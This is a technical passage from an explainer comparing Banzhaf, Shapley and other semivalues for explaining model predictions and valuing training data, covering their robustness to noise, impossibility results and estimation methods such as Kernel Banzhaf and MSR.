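With four features, this gives a weight of 1/4 to each single feature and each triple, and 1/8 to each pair. The fit is 8x₁ + 8x₂ + 8x₃ + 7x₄, which is exact for the empty and full coalitions but predicts 16 for features 1 and 2 together, where the true output is 0. Its squared errors over all sixteen coalitions, weighted equally, sum to 1,920, compared with 576 for the Banzhaf fit. In this example, matching the full prediction exactly makes the fit much less accurate on the other coalitions.

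An analyst may switch off random parts of an input, run the model each time and fit an ordinary regression of the outputs on the on/off patterns. If each part stays on with probability 1/2, the slopes estimate Banzhaf values, whatever the analyst calls them. With another probability p, the predictors are still uncorrelated and the slopes estimate the weighted Banzhaf value for that p. The choice of p can change which feature ranks highest. In the example, features 1 to 3 each have a slope of 19.4 and feature 4 has a slope of 7 when p = 0.9, but feature 4 ranks first when p = 1/2.

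Other sampling designs change what the regression estimates. Suppose we first draw the number of features to keep uniformly from 0 to n, and then choose which ones. An unconstrained regression then gives the Beta Shapley values with α = β = 2. These differ from the Shapley values, even though the design resembles Shapley's equal treatment of sizes. Features 1 to 3 now have slopes of 7.2, just above feature 4's 7. Penalties that shrink the slopes, or extra weight on patterns close to the original input, also change what the regression estimates.

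With fair coin flips, the analyst can leave features out of the regression and the remaining slopes will still be Banzhaf values, as Marichal and Mathonet's 2012 paper shows. The analyst can also add products of features. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) shows that the Banzhaf interaction index of a set of k features is the coefficient of their product in the best fit that allows products of up to k features.

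### Who needs the scores to add up?

A waterfall plot starts at the baseline output and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the prediction. In the example, the Banzhaf bars stop at 25, so the plot needs another bar of 6 for interaction effects that no feature received. Some readers will ask which feature that bar belongs to. Percentages are also ambiguous. Feature 1 has 8/31, or 26%, of the prediction under Shapley, but under Banzhaf its percentage could be 6/31 or 6/25, and neither is a share of the prediction in the ordinary sense.

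Summing scores over groups of features also relies on efficiency. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* describes a model that predicts risks to patients in surgery. The researchers summed the Shapley scores for each physiological signal, so that the totals stayed on roughly the same scale as the model's output. Banzhaf scores for the signals would not add up to the prediction. Even with efficiency, however, a group's summed score can differ from its score as a single unit. The Shapley scores of features 1 and 2 sum to 16, but the two features score 12 when merged.

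Karczmarz and colleagues quote a broader defence of efficiency, that it is a "sanity check" on whether a method accounts for the whole output. As they quote it, this defence applies more to scores with a numerical use, such as explaining an insurance premium, than to picking the top label. The check is easy to pass, because giving each of the four features 7.75 also accounts for all 31. The stronger argument is that attributions in the same units as the score should add up to it. If a lender tells an applicant that existing debt added 8 points to a risk score of 31, the applicant will expect the other entries to supply the remaining 23.

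None of this matters for ranking features, and Karczmarz and colleagues argue that Banzhaf and Shapley values usually rank them alike. They compared the two on models made of decision trees, using four datasets. On three of the datasets, the two orderings of the top ten features differed by one swap on average. This supports using either value for that kind of model, but it doesn't show what happens when large groups of features interact strongly.

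Each feature's average importance is provably the same under the Banzhaf and Shapley values if the features are binary, all inputs are equally likely, and each feature pushes the output in a consistent direction. Average importance here means the mean absolute score over all inputs, with masked features averaged out.

The model in the running example meets these conditions if all sixteen inputs are equally likely. When masked features are averaged out instead of set to 0, Shapley, Banzhaf and every other semivalue give features 1 to 3 an average importance of 3 and feature 4 an average importance of 3.5. But with the baseline of 0, Shapley and Banzhaf rank different features first for the input where all four are present. Agreement averaged over a dataset therefore does not guarantee agreement on a single prediction, which is what an applicant or a patient wants explained.

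### Why rescaling does not repair the total

Multiplying all the scores by 31/25 corrects their total but violates the dummy axiom, as rescaling leave-one-out scores does. In the example, it gives 7.44 for each of features 1 to 3 and 8.68 for feature 4. Voting theorists routinely rescale this way and call the result the normalised Banzhaf index.

Linearity also fails, because the multiplier depends on the game. The example's model is the sum of a part worth 24 and a part worth 7. Rescaling the first part alone multiplies its scores by 24/18, which gives features 1 to 3 a score of 8 each. The second part needs no rescaling and gives feature 4 a score of 7. Rescaling the whole model produces different scores from these. For a model that sums hundreds of decision trees, the analyst therefore cannot score each tree separately and add the results.

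Rescaling can fail or reverse the sign of every score when some features lower the output. Suppose feature 4 subtracts 18 instead of adding 7. The Banzhaf scores are 6, 6, 6 and −18, which sum to zero, so no multiplier can make them sum to the prediction of 6. If feature 4 subtracts 20, the scores sum to −2 and the prediction is 4. The multiplier is then −2, which reverses every sign and gives scores of −12, −12, −12 and 40.

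Normalisation also breaks 2-efficiency. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) has an example that fits the committee described earlier, where a motion needs 9 of 11 votes. If one of the members with three votes absorbs the other, the enlarged member's normalised index is 0.4. If it absorbs the member with two votes instead, the index is 0.412, so it does better by taking over fewer votes. Without normalisation, the scores are 0.5 and 0.4375, so taking over more votes gives the higher score, as expected.

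Adding the same amount to every score also fixes the total. In the example that amount is 6/4 = 1.5. The result is linear and keeps the ranking, but a feature the model ignores would also receive a share of the gap. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so any other correction must violate at least one. An analyst who wants both Banzhaf scores and a complete account can report the gap separately. The gap is zero whenever no three features interact, but large interactions of opposite sign can also cancel out.

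### Do the impossibility theorems spare the Banzhaf value?

A stronger criticism of efficiency is that it makes attributions unreliable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk score. They prove that if a method is complete and linear, no way of reading its scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing on such questions.

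"Complete" here means efficient, with the baseline equal to the model's average output over reference data. "Linear" is weaker than the linearity axiom. It requires only that, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its function would get alone. The theorem also assumes a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and reference data that include values some distance from the input.

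Its proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have identical scores. For example, if a model depends only on income, and its output is 10 for this applicant and 4 on average over the reference data, completeness gives income a score of 6. A second model could have the opposite slope around the applicant's income but still output 10 there, with its outputs at distant incomes adjusted to keep the average at 4. Income would still score 6 and the other features 0, but a small raise would move the output in the opposite direction.

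The theorem as stated does not cover Banzhaf values, because they are not complete. But its proof uses completeness only for functions of one feature, and Banzhaf values are complete for those. If the analyst fills in masked features from the reference data regardless of the known ones, income adds 6 to every coalition. By the dummy axiom, every semivalue then gives income 6, both before and after the change of slope. Banzhaf values, leave-one-out scores and all other semivalues therefore cannot distinguish the same pairs of models either. Bilodeau and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their construction. It does not extend to conditional masking, which they leave to future work even for SHAP.

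The theorem is about the worst case, but a second result is about averages. It concerns models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the reference data, the score at x = 1 and the slope there differ in sign for between 25% and 50% of these models. The models have a single feature, so all semivalues coincide and the result applies unchanged to the Banzhaf value.

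Bilodeau and colleagues blame the failures partly on completeness (efficiency), arguing that a meaningful total has little to do with how a model responds to changes. They also blame the comparison with a distant baseline. For semivalues, that comparison is enough to cause the failures, so giving up efficiency does not prevent them. As a practical example, they cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Near-zero Banzhaf values would not justify that inference either.

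Their experiments covered five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing on almost all of them, while simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. They did not test Banzhaf values. For questions about small changes, they recommend changing the feature and running the model again. In their example, which has ten features and a limit on how steeply the model can change, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of cases where the model is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms.

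## Is the Banzhaf value more stable when model outputs are noisy?

The best-known argument for the Banzhaf value in machine learning is that its rankings change less when the model's outputs contain random error. The supporting theorem and experiments are about training data, and how far the argument applies to features depends on where the error comes from.

### Noise and sampling error

Two runs of the same analysis can produce different scores for two reasons. One is noise in the value function, so that computing v(S) twice gives different numbers. The other is sampling error, because the analyst evaluates only some of the coalitions and draws a different selection each time. Evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions removes the sampling error but not the noise.

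Noise has several sources. Some analysts retrain the model for each set of features instead of masking, and the result of training a neural network depends on random starting weights and random batches of data. A language model that samples its text may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the analyst averages out masked features over a few background rows, v(S) also depends on which rows were drawn.

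A trained credit model with masked features set to fixed reference values has none of these problems. It gives the same v({1, 2}) every time, so any variation in the scores is sampling error. Some uses of language models also avoid noise. For example, Li and colleagues cite work that uses Banzhaf values to trace a generated statement back to parts of the prompt. In that work, v(S) is the probability of the statement given only the parts in S, which is fixed for a fixed model.

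### The safety margin

Wang and Jia (2022) proved the theorem for data valuation in *Data Banzhaf*, published at AISTATS 2023. There, the players are training examples, and v(S) is the test accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Computing each v(S) requires training a model, so noise is hard to avoid. The proof uses nothing specific to training data, so it also holds for features.

Wang and Jia ask how much noise it takes to reverse the ranking of two features. If the features are almost equal, a tiny error is enough, so Wang and Jia consider only pairs that differ clearly under v. For features i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) is the advantage of adding i over adding j. The pair is τ-distinguishable if this advantage, averaged over all such coalitions of the same size, is at least τ for every size from 0 to n − 2. For example, a feature that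 adds 9 to every coalition and one that adds 7 are distinguishable with τ = 2.

The noise consists of 2ⁿ errors, one for each coalition, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. The safety margin of a semivalue is the length of the shortest noise that can tie or reverse a τ-distinguishable pair, in the worst case over all pairs and all value functions. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, τ · 2^(n/2 − 1). The margin is τ for leave-one-out and, for the Shapley value,

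τ (n − 1) / √( Σ 1/C(n − 2, k) ), summed over k from 0 to n − 2.

For τ = 1, the margins are:

| Features | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.84 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13.0 | 512 |

The growth in the last column is less dramatic than it looks, because the noise vector also gets longer as features are added. Errors of typical size σ in all 2ⁿ values have a length of about σ · 2^(n/2), so the Banzhaf value tolerates the same typical error at any n. The other rules tolerate less as n grows. Shapley tolerates 95% as much noise as Banzhaf with four features, 37% as much with ten and 2.5% as much with twenty.

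The proof starts from the gap between two scores. Let w_s be the weight that a semivalue gives each individual coalition of size s, which is q_s / C(n − 1, s) in terms of the size weights. Subtracting one score from the other cancels v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}), which leaves

ψᵢ − ψⱼ = Σ ( w_s + w_(s+1) ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ), summed over all coalitions S without i and j, where s = |S|.

For every semivalue, the coefficients w_s + w_(s+1) are non-negative and sum to one over the coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. If adding i to S always yields exactly τ more than adding j, the gap between their values is τ under every semivalue, and semivalues differ only in how far noise can move it. The most damaging noise is largest on the coalitions with the largest coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, noise can move the gap by at most the product of the Euclidean norms of the noise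 and the coefficients, times √2 because each coefficient applies to two values of v. Since the coefficients sum to one, their norm is smallest when all 2ⁿ⁻² of them are equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value.

The published margins are too large by a factor of √2 because they omit it. For example, under leave-one-out, lowering v(N without j) by τ/2 and raising v(N without i) by τ/2 makes the values of i and j equal, and this noise has length τ/√2. The same factor applies to every semivalue, so the comparison between them still holds.

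For a fixed n, the Banzhaf value shares the largest margin with other rules. Wang and Jia note that the weights can also alternate between one value for even-sized coalitions and another for odd-sized ones, although they see no natural reason to use such a rule. With four features, for example, a rule could give each even-sized coalition a weight of 1/4 and ignore the rest. All these rules have the same sums w_s + w_(s+1) as the Banzhaf value, so they produce the same gaps between scores and the same ranking. The consistency axiom excludes the alternating weights because it requires each weight for n features to be the sum of two neighbouring weights for n + 1 features. Those sums are all equal, so the weights for n features must be equal too.

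The theorem doesn't apply to the running example. Feature 4 contributes 7 more than feature 1 when joining the empty coalition or a single other feature, but 17 less when joining {2, 3}. The sign changes with coalition size, so the pair is not distinguishable for any τ. Without noise, all semivalues rank a distinguishable pair the same way, so the theorem doesn't cover the pairs on which Shapley and Banzhaf disagree, where the choice of rule matters most. For features 1 and 4, the smallest noise vector that produces a tie has length 1.41 under Banzhaf and 1.34 under Shapley, so neither ranking is much more stable than the other.

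### Independent errors

The safety margin is calculated for noise that falls where it does the most harm. Suppose instead that every v(S) has an independent error with variance σ². A marginal contribution is the difference between two values of v, so its variance is 2σ². Each value of v appears in only one of a feature's marginal contributions, so their errors are independent, and the variance of the feature's score is 2σ² times the sum of its squared weights.

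With four features, the Banzhaf value has eight weights of 1/8, which gives 2σ² × 8/64 = σ²/4. The Shapley value has two weights of 1/4 and six of 1/12, which gives 2σ² × (2/16 + 6/144) = σ²/3. With ten features the difference is much larger:

| Variance of one score | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 4 features, noise in every v(S) | 0.25σ² | 0.33σ² |
| 4 features, v(∅) and v(N) exact | 0.22σ² | 0.21σ² |
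| 10 features, noise in every v(S) | 0.0039σ² | 0.046σ² |
| 10 features, v(∅) and v(N) exact | 0.0039σ² | 0.026σ² |

The rows with exact endpoints are often more realistic. If masking is the source of the noise, v(N) has none because nothing is masked, and the analyst can average v(∅) over many runs because it is a single number. The Shapley value gives these two coalitions a large weight, so making them exact reduces its noise more than it reduces the Banzhaf value's. With four features, a Shapley score is then slightly less noisy than a Banzhaf score.

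The variances for ten features are small because each score averages 1,024 independent errors. An analyst who samples 2,000 coalitions out of a million averages only 2,000 errors, so the variance of a Banzhaf score is about 4σ²/2,000 regardless of the number of features.

The errors may also be correlated across coalitions, as when an analyst uses the same small background sample for all of them. If feature 4 is present too often in that sample, masking it lowers the output by too little, and all its marginal contributions are too small by the same amount. By the dummy axiom, its attribution under any semivalue is too small by that amount too. A larger background sample would reduce this error, but switching from Shapley to Banzhaf would not.

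A rule can also have low variance simply because its scores are small. A rule that gives every feature zero has no variance, and the Banzhaf value shrinks the effects of large interactions. In the running example, feature 1 scores 6 under Banzhaf with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, and 8 under Shapley with a standard deviation of 0.58σ. Its score is 12/σ standard deviations above zero under Banzhaf and 13.9/σ under Shapley, so Shapley separates it from the noise slightly better.

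Adding six features that don't affect the model's output leaves both scores unchanged but reduces their noise, so the score-to-noise ratios rise to 96/σ for Banzhaf and 37/σ for Shapley. With ten features, Banzhaf has the higher ratio when two to five features jointly produce an effect, and Shapley does when the effect takes six or more.

### Experiments on training data

Wang and Jia measured the effect of training noise on 2,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard image-recognition dataset, after giving 10% of them wrong labels. They sampled 50,000 subsets for each method and trained a small neural network on each subset with five random seeds, which gave five sets of scores. For 20 of the images, they compared the rankings across seeds using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for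 Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. With leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images in the top or bottom group stayed there in all five runs, for any group size up to half the data.

Much of this contrast may come from the estimators, and Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on them. They estimated Shapley values by adding images in random order, which takes about 2,000 subsets per order, so 50,000 subsets allow only 25 orders. Each image's Shapley score is then an average of 25 marginal contributions. Their Banzhaf estimator reuses every sampled subset for every image, so each score is the difference between two averages of about 25,000 outputs. If the errors are independent, this alone makes the noise variance of the Shapley scores about 1,000 times larger. The experiment shows what a user with a fixed budget would get from these two methods, but it provides little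 evidence about the stability of the exact values.

The five Banzhaf runs also used the same 50,000 subsets. If an image happened to be in subsets that produced good models for other reasons, its score was too high in all five runs. Some of the 0.856 may therefore reflect shared sampling error, which makes the rankings agree even when they are wrong.

In a second experiment, Wang and Jia varied the amount of noise by training on each subset k times and averaging the accuracies. They used 200 examples from the CPU dataset and 500 from CIFAR10, with 2,000 sampled subsets per method, and compared each ranking with a reference ranking from k = 50. Banzhaf rankings stayed closest to their reference, and their lead grew as the noise increased. The result was the same when they used a training method that adds random noise to the model's parameters. These tests again compare each rule together with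 its estimator.

They also designed a test that adds random noise to the performance scores of ten synthetic data points and computes the values exactly. This setup matches the ten-player calculation above. If the errors are independent, the variance of the gap between two points' values is 0.0078σ² under Banzhaf and 0.059σ² under Shapley, a ratio of 7.5, so Banzhaf is still more stable when no estimator is used.

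More stable scores were not always better at identifying bad data. Wang and Jia gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels in each of 13 datasets and flagged the 10% with the lowest scores. They measured success with F1, which is higher when a method finds more of the mislabelled examples and flags fewer good ones. Banzhaf had a higher F1 than Shapley on eight datasets, a lower F1 on four and the same F1 on one. On the Wind dataset, Shapley reached 0.57 and Banzhaf 0.36, while on CIFAR10 Shapley reached 0.15 and Banzhaf 0.22.

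When they instead used the scores to weight examples during training, Banzhaf gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets. Most margins over Shapley were small, such as 74.5% against 74.0% on the MNIST digits, with standard errors of nearly three points.

Later papers on training data also call the Banzhaf value robust, but in other senses. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tests how much rankings change when the analyst changes the measure of model performance. Banzhaf rankings were the most stable on practically every dataset, ahead of Shapley and a Beta Shapley value. For the Titanic dataset, the paper attributes this stability to the performance measures agreeing most on medium-sized coalitions, where Banzhaf concentrates its weight. That agreement depends on the data, and this kind of robustness doesn't involve random error.

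*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) adds noise points to a dataset, which changes the set of players. Under Banzhaf, the noise points score zero and the original points keep their scores, whereas under Shapley the original points' total falls by more than 25%. This is probably because a distant point affects a nearest-neighbour model only when few closer points are present, and Shapley gives such small coalitions much more weight than Banzhaf does.

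### When another p is more stable

Wang and Jia list the worst-case assumption as a limitation, which they accepted because the actual noise is hard to describe. Even for a linear regression with one coefficient and a random starting point, the error of the trained model has a distribution with no convenient formula. A full analysis would also need the noise at every subset. Their margin therefore allows for any pattern of errors, including an adversarial one, and treats an error of a given size as equally likely in every subset.

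Li and Yu (NeurIPS 2023) found in experiments that other weighted Banzhaf values are sometimes more robust than the ordinary one. They modeled the noise as what they call Kronecker noise and proved that the most robust semivalue under this noise model is always a weighted Banzhaf value, with p determined by the noise. They measured robustness by worst-case entropy instead of the safety margin. They also fitted the noise model to real training noise and used it to predict the best p.

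A simple case shows why p depends on the noise. Suppose the errors are independent, but each additional known feature multiplies their variance by r. The gap between two scores is then least noisy when the coefficient of each difference is inversely proportional to its variance, so the coefficients must shrink by a factor of r with each added feature. For a weighted Banzhaf value,

w_s + w_(s+1) = pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²⁻ˢ,

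which changes by a factor of p/(1 − p) with each added feature. Setting this equal to 1/r gives p = 1/(1 + r). Equal noise everywhere gives p = 1/2, the ordinary Banzhaf value. If each known feature halves the variance, the best choice is p = 2/3.

Noise from masking often at least roughly follows this second pattern. If the analyst draws new background rows for each coalition, v(S) tends to become less random as more features are known, and v(N) isn't random at all. This favours a p above 1/2.

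But changing p also changes what the scores measure, and in the running example p = 2/3 would rank features 1 to 3 above feature 4. Repeating each evaluation and averaging the results reduces the noise without changing that, though it requires more model runs.

### Changes to the input or the model

Scores can also change because the applicant's income is slightly different, or because the lender has updated the model. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied both cases for feature attribution itself. Their main bounds give the Banzhaf value no advantage.

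If noise changes every v(S) by at most ε, each marginal contribution changes by at most 2ε, and so does any weighted average of marginal contributions. With n features, the vector of scores therefore moves a Euclidean distance of at most 2√n · ε. The same bounds hold for Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores.

When the input changes, the size of ε depends on the model. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. If the analyst fills in masked features with fixed values, or with values drawn independently of the known features, the same limit applies to every v(S). The scores then move by at most 2√n · L times that distance. Conditional masking replaces L with L + 2BM, where B is a bound on the size of the model's output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the masked features changes with the known ones. M is zero when the features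 are independent and can be large when one feature is almost a linear combination of the others.

When the model changes, ε is the largest difference between the old and new outputs. Conditional masking has an advantage because it counts only differences on realistic inputs, while the other two methods can feed the model unrealistic combinations of features. Someone could exploit those combinations by building a model that gives the same outputs as the old one on real data but hides its reliance on a sensitive feature from SHAP.

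The rules differ if the limit applies to the total length of the change in v, as it does in Wang and Jia's theorem. The length of the change in the scores is then at most a fixed multiple of the length of the change in v:

| Rule | Multiple | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(n/2 − 1) | 0.06 |
| Shapley | √(2/n) | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out | √(n + 1) | 3.32 |

Wang and Jia also proved that Banzhaf has the smallest multiple of all semivalues, but they preferred to compare rankings because semivalues differ in scale. Lin and colleagues showed that Shapley has the smallest multiple among efficient rules (those whose scores sum to the prediction) that keep each score between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions.

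The first kind of bound is usually more relevant to a small change in the input, because such a change can shift the values of many coalitions in the same direction, and averaging does not cancel a shared shift. Lin and colleagues conclude that the stability of the scores depends largely on the stability of the model. In their experiments on wine-quality data and MNIST, Shapley scores changed less under small changes to the input when they trained the network with weight decay, which keeps its parameters small. They describe their bounds as conservative, so actual changes may be much smaller than the bounds allow.

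### Tests on features

Few papers, even from 2025 and 2026, directly compare noisy Shapley and Banzhaf scores for features. Liu and colleagues report that Banzhaf values tend to be more robust in explainable AI, but they cite Wang and Jia's work on training data and the tree-model study by Karczmarz and colleagues. Wang and Jia describe the tree-model finding as being about calculations with low numerical precision. The resulting rounding errors can arise inside the algorithm that computes the scores even when every v(S) is exact, so the finding does not test the theorem.

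Liu and colleagues ran noise experiments on features as part of an evaluation on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features. They found their regression-based estimator more robust to noise than earlier estimators of Banzhaf values. Because the comparison was between estimators of the same value, it does not show whether Shapley scores would have been less stable.

A small model could be tested directly. With ten features, the same 1,024 noisy outputs are enough to compute both the Banzhaf and Shapley scores exactly, and repeating this a few times would show how often each ranking changes.

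## How are Banzhaf values and other semivalues computed?

An exact Banzhaf value for a model with n features depends on every coalition. If the model's output on a single coalition changes by 1, every feature's score moves by 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. An analyst who can only run the model and observe its output therefore needs all 2ⁿ runs. The same is true of the Shapley value and any other semivalue that gives weight to every coalition size, but leave-one-out needs only n + 1 runs.

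Some models have a structure that allows an exact calculation without listing every coalition. For other models, the analyst can estimate the scores by running the model on a random sample of coalitions. With twenty features, a change in one coalition's output changes a Banzhaf score by only about two millionths of that amount, so leaving out any single coalition matters little.

### Which models allow an exact calculation?

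Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, assume that the features are independent and that v(S) is the model's average output when the features outside S vary at random. They prove that computing a semivalue is then about as hard as computing the model's average output, provided the semivalue gives the empty coalition some weight. ("About as hard" means that a fast method for one gives a fast method for the other, where fast means that the time grows polynomially with n.)

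The Shapley and Banzhaf values both meet this condition, so they are tractable for the same models. The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. It is intractable in general for logistic regression, even though that model only applies an S-shaped curve to a linear model's output, so switching from Shapley to Banzhaf doesn't help there. Leave-one-out gives the empty coalition no weight and averages over one feature at a time, so it is easy to compute even when the average output is not.

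The Banzhaf value needs fewer averages than the Shapley value. The weighted Banzhaf value of feature i is the average output when i is known minus the average output when i is masked, where each other feature is known with probability p. The Banzhaf value is the case p = 1/2, so it takes only two averages.

Computing any other semivalue takes up to 2n averages, two for each of n values of p. In the running example, the difference for feature 1 is 24p². Substituting p = z/(1 + z) and multiplying by (1 + z)³ gives 24z² + 24z³. The coefficients show that feature 1 adds a total of 24 to coalitions of size two, 24 to coalitions of size three and nothing to smaller ones. Barceló and colleagues recover these coefficients by solving n linear equations. The analyst can then apply any size weights.

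### Reusing every run for every feature

When the model is a black box, the analyst can estimate the same two averages from a sample. Wang and Jia's maximum sample reuse (MSR) draws m coalitions uniformly at random and runs the model once on each. It estimates the Banzhaf value of feature i as the mean output of the sampled coalitions that contain i, minus the mean output of those that don't. Over all sixteen coalitions in the example, the mean output is 10 when feature 4 is included and 3 when it isn't, so the feature's exact Banzhaf value is 7.

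Plain Monte Carlo sampling instead handles each feature separately. It draws coalitions without i, runs the model with and without i, and averages the differences. The runs for one feature don't help with the next. In their paper on Kernel Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues compare how many runs the two methods need to keep the total squared error, summed over features, below ε times the largest squared output. With a failure probability of δ, the numbers are of the order of

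- (n²/ε) log(n/δ) for plain Monte Carlo
- (n/ε) log(n/δ) for MSR.

Reuse also has a drawback, because the two means come from different coalitions. With 96 runs on the running example, plain Monte Carlo gets 12 differences per feature. For feature 4 every difference is 7, so the estimate is exact, while for feature 1 the differences are either 0 or 24 and the standard error is 3. MSR has a standard error of about 1.6 for feature 4 and 1.7 for feature 1. It does worse on feature 4 because the combination of features 1, 2 and 3 may appear more often in one group of coalitions than in the other.

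A simple difference of means works for the Banzhaf value because a separate coin flip decides whether each feature is present, so the coalitions with feature i and those without it have the same mix of other features. No sampling scheme achieves this for the Shapley value. Such a scheme would have to include each feature independently of the others, and any scheme that does so while treating the features alike gives a weighted Banzhaf value instead.

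Shapley estimates can still reuse runs, but the outputs need unequal weights. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula that divides each coalition's weight in the semivalue by the probability of drawing that coalition. If the analyst first draws a size k uniformly from 0 to n and then a coalition of that size, its output has weight (n + 1)/k for members and −(n + 1)/(n − k) for the other features. With 20 features, these weights range in size from about 1 to 21, so a few very small or very large coalitions can dominate a Shapley estimate. Banzhaf weights under uniform sampling are always 2 and −2. The effect on the accuracy of Shapley estimates is moderate, since the bound on the variance grows only with log n.

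### Kernel Banzhaf

Banzhaf values are the slopes of the best linear fit to v over all coalitions, so a regression on a sample of coalitions can estimate them. Kernel Banzhaf works as follows:

1. Draw a coalition uniformly at random and add its complement, so that each feature is in exactly one of the two.
2. Repeat until there are m coalitions, with m greater than n, and run the model on each.
3. Code each feature as +1/2 if present and −1/2 if absent, and fit the outputs by ordinary least squares without an intercept. The slopes are the estimated scores.

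When each coalition is paired with its complement, only the difference between their outputs affects the slopes, so any constant cancels. Pairing also removes the errors caused by interactions between two features. If features 1 and 2 add an amount d only when both are present, the difference is d when both are in the first coalition, −d when both are in the second, and 0 when they are split. A linear function with a slope of d/2 for each feature fits this exactly. Kernel Banzhaf is therefore exact for a model without interactions among three or more features, once the sample determines all n slopes.

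Larger interactions do cause errors. Suppose the sample in the running example consists of four pairs: N and ∅; {1, 2, 3} and {4}; {1, 4} and {2, 3}; and {2, 4} and {1, 3}. The outputs within these pairs differ by 31, 17, 7 and 7, and the regression gives features 1 to 4 scores of 12, 12, 0 and 7. The score for feature 4 is correct after these eight runs. Features 1 to 3 should score 6 each, and they do once the sample covers all eight pairs.

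Liu and colleagues prove that if m is on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(δε), then with probability 1 − δ the squared error is at most εγ times the squared length of the true score vector. Here γ is the squared misfit of the regression over all coalitions, divided by the squared length of the fitted part. It is 0 if v is proportional to the coded features and about 2 in the running example. In their experiments, the median γ was around 100 on the datasets small enough to compute it.

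With γ = 100, guaranteeing a relative squared error of 0.1 would require an ε of 0.001, and so at least on the order of 1,000 runs per feature. Actual errors were far smaller, even with only 20 runs per feature. One reason is that the regression has no intercept, so γ includes the average output in the misfit even though pairing cancels it. In the running example, the average output accounts for over half of the misfit.

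The experiments covered eight datasets and used tree-based models, because exact Banzhaf values are available for trees. The table gives each method's median relative squared error over 50 runs on five of the datasets, with m = 20n.

| Dataset | Features | Monte Carlo | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
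| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | below 0.0001 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest error on all eight datasets. MSR had the highest, although its theoretical bound is better than that of plain Monte Carlo. The values in the MSR column are close to the relative squared error expected for a model with no interactions, which is about (n − 1)/m, or just under 0.05 here. The other two methods make no error on such a model. The tested models were therefore probably close to additive, which favours Kernel Banzhaf and plain Monte Carlo. Results for small neural networks agreed with those for trees, but a model dominated by large interactions would be a harder test.

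In Liu and colleagues' noise tests, plain Monte Carlo did worst at every noise level, and Kernel Banzhaf's lead over MSR disappeared as the noise grew.

The regression extends to other semivalues, but with a looser error bound. The bound gains a factor that equals 1 for Banzhaf values and grows as the weights of neighbouring coalition sizes become more unequal. Early experiments suggested that this also limits accuracy in practice.

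### Estimators for any semivalue

According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, by a different group of Liu and colleagues, most of these estimators are versions of one method. The analyst chooses a simpler function h that approximates v and whose scores are easy to compute exactly. The estimate is the exact score of h plus a correction, which is the weighted average of v(S) − h(S) over the sampled coalitions. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if h is a poor approximation, but a better h makes the correction less noisy. In the running example, the best linear fit explains 52% of the variance of v, so only the other 48% adds noise to the correction.

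Some estimators use h = 0, regression methods use a linear h, and MSR behaves as if h were constant within each of its two groups of coalitions. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the error depends only on h and on how the analyst samples coalitions. This approximation is accurate when the number of runs is proportional to n times a power of log n.

The group's estimator, EASE, chooses both to minimise the error. It uses a pilot sample to fit h and determine which coalitions to sample more often, then draws new coalitions for the estimate. In their tests, it had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators for several semivalues at the same number of runs.

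A more flexible h can capture interactions that a linear function misses. Thies and colleagues use boosted decision trees in ProxySHAP, which builds on RegressionMSR, a method by Witter's group. They run the original model on sampled coalitions and train the trees to predict its output from which features are present. They compute the trees' scores exactly and use MSR to estimate the scores for the trees' prediction errors.

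The exact step is possible because a coalition reaches a given leaf of a tree only if it contains certain features, say r of them, and lacks certain others, say ℓ of them. Each of the r features gets the leaf's output times the probability that a random coalition meets all the other conditions. This probability is

- pʳ⁻¹(1 − p)^ℓ for the weighted Banzhaf value
- 1/2^(r+ℓ−1) for the Banzhaf value
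- 1/(r · C(r + ℓ, r)) for the Shapley value.

The ℓ features that must be absent get negative amounts by the same reasoning, and adding up over leaves and trees gives the scores.

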